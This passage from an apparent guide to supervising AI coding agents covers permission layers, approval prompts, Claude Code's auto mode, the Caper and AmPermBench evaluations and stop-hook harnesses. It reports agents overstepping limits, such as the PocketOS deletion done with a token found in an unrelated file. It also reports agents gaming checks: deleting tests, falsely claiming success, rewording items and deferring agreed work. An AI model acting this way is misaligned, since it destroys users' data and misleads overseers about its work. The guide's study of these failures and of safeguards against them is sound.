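Outside the user's computer, credentials such as passwords and access keys limit what the agent can do. Companies usually keep a staging environment for trials separate from the production environment that serves real customers, and a credential can be restricted to one of them. If the agent has only the payment company's test key, it can't charge a real card, even if it mistakes production for staging. An instruction not to charge real cards can't prevent that error, because an agent that misidentifies the environment will also misjudge whether the instruction applies.

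The last layer is a delay or an undo option at the service that carries out the action. If a hosting company waits two days before it erases a deleted database, the customer can still get the data back even if every earlier layer failed or the customer approved the deletion by mistake. A delay doesn't help with a leaked password or an email that has already gone out.

### A scope for the payment library

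For the shop, the layers could combine like this:

| Action | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project and run its tests | Allowed | The harness, with tests running in the sandbox |
| Edit files on a separate branch | Allowed once the plan has approval | The harness |
| Install a package | Ask each time | A confirmation step that names the package |
| Change the main branch | Refused | The service that hosts the code |
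| Charge or refund a card | Test account only | The only payment key on the machine |
| Reach the live database | Impossible | No production credentials on the machine |
| Deploy to the live site | Separate approval | A button in the deployment system that only the developer can press |
| Delete stored data | Reversible for 48 hours | The hosting company |

The developer has already agreed to the new payment library, so confirming its installation takes her a few seconds. The rule is meant to make the agent ask before installing any other package it decides it needs.

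Without production credentials, the agent can write the data migration in item 6 and try it on invented customers, but the developer has to run it on the live records herself. She should reword the item to say so, or the agent won't be able to finish the agreed work.

The separate approval for deployment would have helped most in her case. When the agent removed the old library on its branch, the live site would still have had the old refund code. She could have tried a refund before deploying and found that it failed. But none of these limits would have made the agent write the new refund code.

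### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. A company called Railway hosted the database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

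By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the production volume within nine seconds.

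Railway's programming interface deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. Abdelwahab confirms this on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the older interface the agent used had no such delay.

The next morning, Crane wrote, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. He restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He believed the newer backups had been deleted with the volume. But Railway had offsite backups, and on Sunday Crane said the data had been recovered. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane and Railway's chief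 executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. PocketOS still spent more than 30 hours without knowing whether it would get the data back.

Railway then changed its interface so that every deletion is reversible for 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

Much of the story comes only from Crane:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
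| The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume | Crane and Railway |
| The deletion ran at once and had no undo | Crane and Railway |
| Railway recovered the data | Crane and Railway |
| The task was routine work in staging | Crane |
| PocketOS had created the token only for managing domains | Crane |
| The project's written rules should have prevented this | Crane |
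| Rental firms had no bookings on Saturday morning | Crane |
| Railway offered no token with narrower access | Crane, but Railway disagrees |

The agent's "confession", which Crane quotes at length, is no better evidence than the apology Summer Yue received after her agent deleted her email.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the setup page didn't make this obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped this request. But PocketOS needed a token for managing domains, perhaps including those of its live site, and the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works more than what it can do there. A token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete a production database. It would have been safest to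 keep the token off any machine the agent could search.

A confirmation step in Cursor might not have saved the database either. The request contained the word "delete" but identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so nothing in it showed that the volume held live bookings.

### How people answer confirmation steps

A product's designers have to decide when a confirmation step appears, how much it covers and what it tells the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives examples of how much products differ. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later its pull request. Codex and Gemini CLI ask when the agent needs more access than it has. Cursor lets administrators set an action to go ahead, show a warning, require a stronger check or fail.

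If an agent asks for approval too often, users develop approval fatigue and click "yes" without reading. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove inattention, since most of the commands were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of plans, so they were willing to refuse when they had something substantial to read.

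Anthropic also directly tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

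These people weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than the shop's developer would. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the drop over a session fits with *Let the Agent Do It?*, where interviewees and survey participants said they had given up reviewing prompts because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information.

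According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script.

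Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that more experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command.

Prompts could also be more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could reverse the action. For the shop's data migration, a prompt that reads "Convert 12,000 live customer records? Last backup: 09:00 today" would give the developer more to check than "Run `npm run migrate`?"

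### What 200 prompts a day cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer answers 200 permission prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each. That takes about 33 minutes. If two of the prompts are for harmful actions and she catches 70% of such cases, she approves an average of 0.6 harmful actions a day (2 × 0.3), or three in a five-day week.

Now suppose she sees only a handful of prompts, reads them properly and catches 95% of the harmful actions. Then 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 harmful actions get through per day, or one every two weeks. She also saves most of her half hour.

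The 70% may be optimistic. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, about 1.7 of the two harmful actions would get through every day.

Reducing the number of prompts helps only if the important ones remain. If the filtering system drops one of the two that matter, that action always gets through, and the daily total becomes 1 + 0.05 = 1.05, which is worse than answering all 200 prompts. In general, if the system passes on to the user a share *f* of the actions that matter, 2 × (1 − 0.95*f*) get through each day. This is below 0.6, the total when the user answers all 200, only when *f* is above about 74%.

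One way to reduce the number of approval prompts is to ask about a whole batch of work at once. *Aegis OS* describes a design in which the agent works on a private copy of the project and the user approves the result when the agent wants to save it. In a controlled test, this design produced one prompt per 30 tool calls.

### Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a model makes most of the decisions about what the agent may do without asking. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the built-in default on every plan from version 2.1.283. A project's settings files can't turn it on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't loosen the user's permissions.

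Anthropic sorts tool calls into three tiers. Reading and searching always go ahead, as do actions the user's narrow rules allow. File edits inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. The reviewing model checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites.

That review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reasons about the same material before making the final decision. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the reason and should look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness asks the user, or stops the run if no user is present.

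Auto mode's 17% miss rate on 52 real overeager actions is the result of both stages. Anthropic also tested the quick filter alone and counted needless blocks on 10,000 of its employees' tool calls:

| | Needless blocks | Missed overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more overeager actions through. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful those actions are. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 commands are overeager. The quick filter alone would miss 0.33 of them and block about 85 harmless commands. Both stages together would miss 0.85 and block four. Using the quick filter alone would therefore prevent one more overeager action for about every 156 extra needless blocks. If each block took a minute of the user's time, relying on the filter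 alone would be worthwhile only if an average overeager action did more harm than the loss of about two and a half hours. Deleting live payment records would do far more harm than that, but most overeager actions wouldn't.

The 17% is itself uncertain. Nine misses out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and it is often harder to decide whether what the user said permits an action.

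Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The modes weren't randomly assigned, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This shows that auto mode saves the user's attention, but not that the user would have approved everything the agent did in that time.

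### AmPermBench and unclear requests

Ji and colleagues built AmPermBench to test auto mode on requests that leave the limits unclear. It has 128 prompts about deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts vary in how specific they are, how many things they could affect and whether those things are in a high-impact environment. For each prompt, fixed rules determine exactly which items the agent may touch. In one prompt, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also lists jobs for other tickets and other owners.

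Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode did much worse than in Anthropic's own tests:

| Actions counted | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% (115 of 142) | 19.8% (22 of 111) |
| The 160 that the reviewing model saw | 70.3% (64 of 91) | 31.9% (22 of 69) |

The other 93 actions were file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review. Of these, 51 were unauthorised. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it often deleted the entry from the file that listed the stored items. It did this because editing the list was the easiest way left to do what the user had asked, not to evade the check.

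How much this matters depends on the project. In many systems, editing a local list wouldn't remove the stored files. But some teams keep the configuration of their live systems in the project, and editing it can affect those systems later. In the shop, auto mode would let the agent delete the old refund code without review.

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their 81.0% miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Tasks that involved removing stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be about 64%. The researchers ran each prompt once, with one model, in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since then.

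In the test's high-impact environments, auto mode's misses of unauthorised actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its needless blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The reviewing model seems to have become stricter overall without getting much better at distinguishing permitted targets from forbidden ones. Tuning may not solve this. The model doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it often lacks the information to determine who owns a job or a branch. Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode could ask for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

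Overall, the share of tasks that the agent completed safely was 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Approving a command by its effects

Another approach is to run the command first and decide afterwards whether to keep the result. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system built around this idea. It works in five steps:

1. Save a snapshot of the sandbox that holds the project.
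2. Run the command there with the network switched off.
3. Write a short report of what happened, such as changes to files, attempts to reach the network and reads of stored passwords.
4. Have a separate model compare the report with the user's request.
5. Keep the result, or restore the snapshot and tell the agent why.

This helps when the text of a command doesn't reveal its effects. For example, `make clean` may delete only temporary files in one project but source code in another, depending on a file it reads.

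The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of coding jobs with a hidden risk, and on 102 tasks of their own in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each of those 102 was paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

| Approval system | Harm in SABER | Harm from hidden effects | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
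| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two systems inside Claude Code, because they used the same harness, agent and reviewing model. The reviewing model came from OpenAI, so the auto mode figures don't describe Anthropic's product as users get it. 275 of SABER's tasks contain planted instructions, so it isn't purely a test of ordinary work.

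In a further experiment, the reviewing model allowed less harm and blocked fewer harmless tasks when it saw a command's observed effects than when it had only the conversation and the command. With only the conversation and the command, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the observed effects, harm was 7.8% and needless blocks fell to 1.0%.

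In one case, the user asked for a database migration, and auto mode allowed a command that also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the reviewing model blocked the command and the system restored the data. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that converted the records. The shop's data migration could go wrong the same way, and the developer would be unlikely to spot it from the command alone.

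Caper's review took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second to each command it allowed. On SABER, Caper reduced the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. Caper doesn't review file edits, so it wouldn't have caught the shop's three early edits.

Restoring the snapshot also can't reverse anything outside the sandbox, so the researchers switched the network off. An agent doing PocketOS's staging work might well have needed access to Railway. If the sandbox had allowed that connection, the request to delete the volume would have reached Railway before the reviewing model saw the report. Restoring the snapshot wouldn't have brought the database back, though Railway's new 48-hour delay on deletions would have made it recoverable.

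## Getting agreed work finished and checking that it is

To get all eight items finished, the developer needs more than permission limits. She needs a record of what is still open and a harness that keeps the agent working until nothing is. The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn the approved plan into a list in a file, outside the model's context.
2. Give each item a check that can fail.
3. Have the agent work on one item at a time.
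4. Set the harness to refuse to end the run while items are open, unless the agent is waiting for the developer.
5. Have a separate reviewer, human or model, compare the result with the list.
6. Accept, reject or formally defer each item.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from practitioners, mainly at Anthropic, who describe what worked in a few long runs. Researchers have measured the problems more carefully than the fixes.

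### A list outside the model's context

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a design for jobs too long for one context window. The agent uses the first session only to prepare. It expands the user's request into a file of required features, writes a script that sets up the project, and starts a progress file for later sessions to update. For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, the file listed over 200 features, each with test steps and marked as failing.

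The list was a response to two failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done, which is harder to do when a file lists 140 features as still failing.

According to Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document. Since the format doesn't prevent changes, the shop's developer should keep the agreed list where the agent can read it but not write to it, and let the agent keep its own notes in a second file.

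A list helps an agent that has lost track of its work, but losing track may not be the main problem. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined all 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed on the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark using the openJiuwen harness. The harness had condensed the conversation in only one of 63 tasks, so the agent had rarely lost its record of earlier work. It lacked a reliable way to verify that it had finished. A progress file without checks would probably have helped little here, though other models or longer jobs may differ.

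### Checks that can fail

A check on new work should fail before the agent starts and pass when it has finished. "A customer can pay" would pass today, because the old library still works, so the check has to confirm that the payment went through the new one. For the shop, the checks could be:

| Item | Check |
|---|---|
| 1. New library | The project installs from scratch and the new library loads |
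| 2. Charges | A €20 payment through the new library appears in the test account |
| 3. Webhooks | A genuine test message marks the order as paid, and a forged one changes nothing |
| 4. Refunds | The new library refunds €5 of that payment, and the test account shows it |
| 5. Retries | After one simulated network fault, the shop charges the card exactly once |
| 6. Data migration | 200 invented customers go in, and the same 200 come out in the new format |
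| 7. Tests | The tests fail when someone deliberately breaks the refund code |
| 8. Removal | No file uses the old library, and all the checks above still pass |

The webhook check includes a forged message because code that accepts every message would pass the first half of the check. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding jobs, takes the same precaution when it tests an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs must stop with an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors and runs every program to the end can't pass.

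Each check should also cover the finished result, not just the steps towards it. *RUIBench* (2026) had coding agents control robots. Claude Code claimed success at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The researchers then added checks after each grasp and placement. Telling the agent which actions had failed reduced the share of failures reported as successes from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries reduced it to 75.0%, but the agents didn't complete more tasks. Robot work differs from coding, but a saved file and a clean compile are similarly weak evidence that a customer can get a refund.

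### One item at a time

Prabaker and Wilson, who work in Anthropic's Applied AI team, describe what each coding session does under the 2025 design:

1. Find the project folder and read the progress file.
2. Start the program and run a quick test to confirm that it works.
3. Choose exactly one feature that still fails.
4. Build it and try it in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
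6. If any features remain, start another session with a fresh context.

The fresh context also addressed what Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up early as it approached its perceived context limit. Summarising the conversation didn't stop this, but starting a new session with written handover notes did. This is better evidence of the habit than the few excuses about session length in Claude Code's messages, though Anthropic gives no rates.

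Opus 4.5 had largely lost the habit, so Anthropic stopped using fresh sessions. With Opus 4.6 it also stopped dividing the work into pieces, and the agent still built coherently for over two hours. A developer with a recent model may therefore not need to divide the work to keep the agent on track. Doing so still helps if the run stops early, because the shop would have four finished items, whereas an agent that worked on everything at once might leave eight half-finished ones.

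### Refusing to end the run

Agents often stop with time left. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found 124 runs in which the agent stopped before its budget ran out without having passed the hidden tests. The paper's description of these attempts as nearly complete seems generous, since their average partial scores were 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code, 0.42 for MiniMax M3 and between 0.22 and 0.39 for the other models.

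A harness can check the work when the agent tries to stop. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes this check in Claude Code, where a hook is a script or prompt that the harness runs at a set point. The Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding, and receives the agent's last message and a list of background tasks still running. It can let the agent stop, or block it and give a reason, which the model receives as its next instruction. The hook doesn't run if the user interrupts the agent, so she can always stop the work herself.

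Claude Code offers several versions of this check:

| Mechanism | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop hook with a script | Anything the script can test | Someone has to write the script |
| Stop hook with a second agent | The project, using its own tools | The second agent can misjudge what it finds |
| `/goal` command | The conversation only | It can't run a test or open a file |
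| TaskCompleted hook | One item, as the agent marks it complete | It depends on the agent using the built-in task list |

The `/goal` command is the easiest to use. The user types a condition, and after every turn a small model checks whether the conversation shows that the condition is met. Anthropic advises writing conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test command that finishes without errors. "All eight items are complete" would be a poor condition for the shop, because the evaluator might have little evidence except the agent's own claim.

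Other products can do the same. Tencent's *Keep CodeBuddy Working Until a Goal Is Met* describes an almost identical command. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

### When the agent should stop and wait

A check that keeps an agent working can also make it continue without a required approval. *Push Your Agent* (2026) describes a controller for jobs with a target count, such as a number of issues to fix, where a separate program verifies each one. Until the agent reaches the target, the controller blocks it from finishing or asking the user questions. The paper classes an early question as "premature stopping". This approach may suit a long queue of similar records that don't require anyone to make decisions.

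In the shop, the check would cause the fault the developer wants to prevent. The agent would send its plan, ask for approval and be told that eight items were still open. It could then satisfy the check only by starting work before the developer had approved the plan.

`/goal` has a milder version of the problem. Setting a goal starts a turn immediately. The evaluator can return "not yet met", "met" or "impossible", but it has no verdict for "waiting for the user". While the developer is thinking about the plan, it will probably return "not yet met", which starts another turn. The goal doesn't change the agent's permissions, so a hard gate would still stop it, but repeated instructions to continue could weaken a soft gate.

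Claude Code returns control after several turns without a tool call, but an agent can prevent this by rereading files while it waits. The developer could instead add to the goal's condition "or Claude has asked for a required approval and has changed nothing since". The goal would then clear while the agent waits, and she would set it again after approving.

A script can treat waiting as a valid ending in its own right. This is a stop check for the payment library, in pseudocode:

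```
function on_stop(run):
    if run.refusals >= 10 or run.cost >= run.budget:
        return END("out of budget")

    if not approved("plan"):
        if plan_sent():
            return END("waiting for approval of the plan")
        run.refusals += 1
        return CONTINUE("Send the plan. Change nothing.")

    open = []
    waiting = []
    for item in agreed_items:              # in plan order
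        if deferred_by_user(item) or passes(item.check):
            skip to the next item
        if unanswered_question(item) or needs_any(item, waiting):
            add item to waiting
        else:
            add item to open

    if open is not empty:
        run.refusals += 1
        return CONTINUE("Still open: " + open +
                        ". Ask before any step that needs approval.")
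    if waiting is not empty:
        return END("waiting for the developer: " + waiting)
    return END("ready for review")
```

The functions `approved` and `deferred_by_user` read a record that only the developer can write to. `unanswered_question` covers requests for approval and for things the agent lacks, such as a login.

In the shop's run, the agent could have answered the question about webhooks and stopped, because the plan had not yet been approved. Hours later, when it tried to leave refunds and retries for "Phase 2", the check would have listed both as open and sent the agent back to work. Once both passed, the agent would have asked permission to convert the live records. The old library can't be removed until those records are converted, so the run would have ended with items 6 and 8 waiting for the developer.

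An agent could avoid work by asking an unnecessary question about every item. It would gain little, since the run would end as "waiting" and a single reply would reopen the work. The developer should still count these questions, because each one can delay the work by several hours if she is asleep.

### A reviewer who works from the list

"Ready for review" means only that the checks passed. Someone still has to compare the result with the list of agreed work, and it shouldn't be the agent that did the work. Anthropic found that agents asked to judge their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

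Its March 2026 design therefore uses three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds the program, and an evaluator tries to use it. In the first version, the generator and evaluator agreed on what "done" meant before each piece of work. One piece, a game level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the generator had to try again.

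Anthropic compared this three-agent setup with a single agent, using the same model and a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game. It took about six hours and $200, according to Prabaker and Wilson, and Anthropic says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. This is one pair of runs, and the planner had also made the job much bigger, so the comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed.

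The evaluator's reports are more direct evidence. When the team had a simpler version of the harness build a music program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound, and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it. The shop's developer should worry about stubs like these, which the evaluator found because it tried the features.

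A separate reviewer can still be too lenient. Anthropic's early evaluators found real problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. Prabaker and Wilson add that some evaluators deferred bugs they found, the same fault they were supposed to catch. The team spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and correcting its instructions wherever its judgment differed from a person's.

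It may also help to hide the agent's account of its work from the reviewer. *StateAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates a computer, with a separate gate that checks the work when the agent says it has finished. The gate has access to the user's original words and the machine, but not to the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping. It has to find the file or database that the task was meant to change, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. The agent gets up to three rounds to fix any problems the gate finds.

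*RUIBench* provides some measured support for checking an agent's work a second time. A review of only the final images the agent had already received identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 80.9% of Codex's. In those cases, the agents had evidence of failure but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The developer should check the reviewer's facts as well as its verdict. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports an experiment in which all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and 11 others went beyond their authorised scope. In another experiment, correct facts didn't always lead to the requested verdict. A reviewer that says "refunds work" should attach the test account's record of the €5 refund.

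### Searching for stubs and excuses

A text search takes seconds and can point the reviewer to places worth reading. This command searches the lines the agent has added since it left the main branch:

```
git diff main...HEAD | grep -nEi \
  '^\+.*(TODO|FIXME|not implemented|for now|simplified|in a real)'
```

The first search covers only committed work, so the final report needs a separate search for phrases such as "Phase 2", "next PR", "follow-up", "out of scope" and "pre-existing". A third search can check for tests the agent has switched off and for changes to the settings that determine which code the tests must cover.

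When a search for unfinished code finds a match, the result should be a question rather than an automatic refusal. If the stop check rejects the word "TODO", the agent can pass by deleting the comment and leaving the work unfinished. The only support for these searches is practitioners' experience, and the searches miss some stubs.

### Deciding on each item

The developer then accepts, rejects or defers each item. She accepts refunds because the test account shows the €5. She rejects retries because the shop also retries declined cards, and she sends the item back to the agent with a note of that failure. She defers the live data migration to Thursday morning, when she will run the script herself.

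The deferral is added to the agreed list with her name, the date and the reason, as a sound deferral usually requires. Removing the old library also moves to Thursday because it depends on the migration. A model reviewer can recommend a deferral, but only the developer can grant it. Otherwise, one model could propose moving refunds to "Phase 2" and another could approve the change without the developer.

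### How completion checks fail

An agent can complete a checklist without really checking its work. *Finding the Right Fit* includes three tasks in which the agent noticed that something was wrong, then blamed a cause outside its work, such as a fault in its own tests. It still reported at the end that it had verified every requirement. In all three tasks, the grader's tests failed on the problem the agent had dismissed.

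A long list of tests can make work look checked when it isn't. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an agent that wrote 154 tests, none of which covered the app's core flow. The agent also merged changes before any check had started, and branch protection allowed this because no check existed yet to block the merge. The stop check should therefore count a missing result as a failure.

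The agent may also weaken or delete tests. In *that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a developer describes an agent that dealt with failing tests by deleting them. He didn't want to block edits to test files, since much of the agent's proper work involved them, so he added one line to its standing instructions: "The only thing worse than a failing test is a reduction in test coverage". He says the problem never came back, but that is one person's experience.

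*Multi-step SWE* uses stronger measures. Its grader rebuilds the program from source, so nothing the agent compiled earlier can affect the result. The agent's code runs under an account that can't write the score or read the expected answers, and the grader ends the agent's processes before calculating the score. For some tasks, it also changes the numbers in public tests so that memorised answers fail. The shop doesn't need all of this, but its developer can keep the eight checks outside the project and vary the refund amount. She can also disregard the agent's own tests when she judges whether an item works, because an agent that writes both the code and its only test can make the same mistake in both. *Knowing When to Stop* likewise disregarded the agent's own tests when judging whether it had verified a repair.

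An agent can also reword an item to match what it built. For example, it might change "Customers can get refunds" to "refund screen in place", so the check passes even if refunds don't work. Anthropic's 2026 design has this risk because the generator and evaluator negotiate the criteria between themselves and could settle for less than the user wanted. A read-only list prevents the agent from rewriting items. If the agent thinks an item is wrong, it can propose new wording and wait for approval.

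An agent that resumes work can mistake earlier progress for completion, as Anthropic saw in 2025. It should begin the new session by running all eight checks, without relying on the old session's notes. Later work may also have broken something that passed before.

Finally, a loop can spend money without making progress. Claude Code ends the turn after a Stop hook has blocked it from ending eight times in a row, but the count resets whenever the agent calls a tool. An agent that runs one pointless command between attempts to stop would never reach the limit. The pseudocode avoids this with a count that never resets and a limit on cost. Resuming a `/goal` also resets its turn count and spending figures, so the developer has to add up the figures from each session herself.

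### Tracking both faults over many runs

One good run says little about the next. A developer who delegates regularly can keep a line for each run with the following entries:

- the model, the version of the harness and the wording of the assignment
- the number of approval gates, and any change made before approval
- the items agreed, finished, deferred with her consent and avoided
- any claim of completion that turned out to be false

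Early starts and deferrals belong in the same record because fixing one may worsen the other, as may have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. If deferrals fall after the developer adds a stop check, she should see whether early starts have risen.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent has a fault in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

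*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 50 runs, that is about 5.8%. So after 50 runs without a fault, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is no higher than 5.8%. The same kind of limit for other results is:

| Runs | No faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

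The limits assume that the runs are independent and that she notices every fault. If her reviews catch only 70% of faults, finding none in 50 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8.3%. For early starts, she should count only runs that had a gate, because an agent can't start early when it has nothing to wait for. A run with eight agreed items gives the agent more chances to defer work than a run with one, so it helps to compare deferral rates between jobs of similar size.

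The count has to restart when the model or harness changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. A change may also happen without the user doing anything, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026. Earlier runs are still a reason to expect similar behaviour, but they no longer count towards the limit.

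After an update, the developer can repeat some old jobs on copies of the project before she trusts the agent with new ones. Ten repeats would reveal only a large change. If the new version failed in 10% of runs, she would still have a 35% chance of seeing no failures in ten runs, and she would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.
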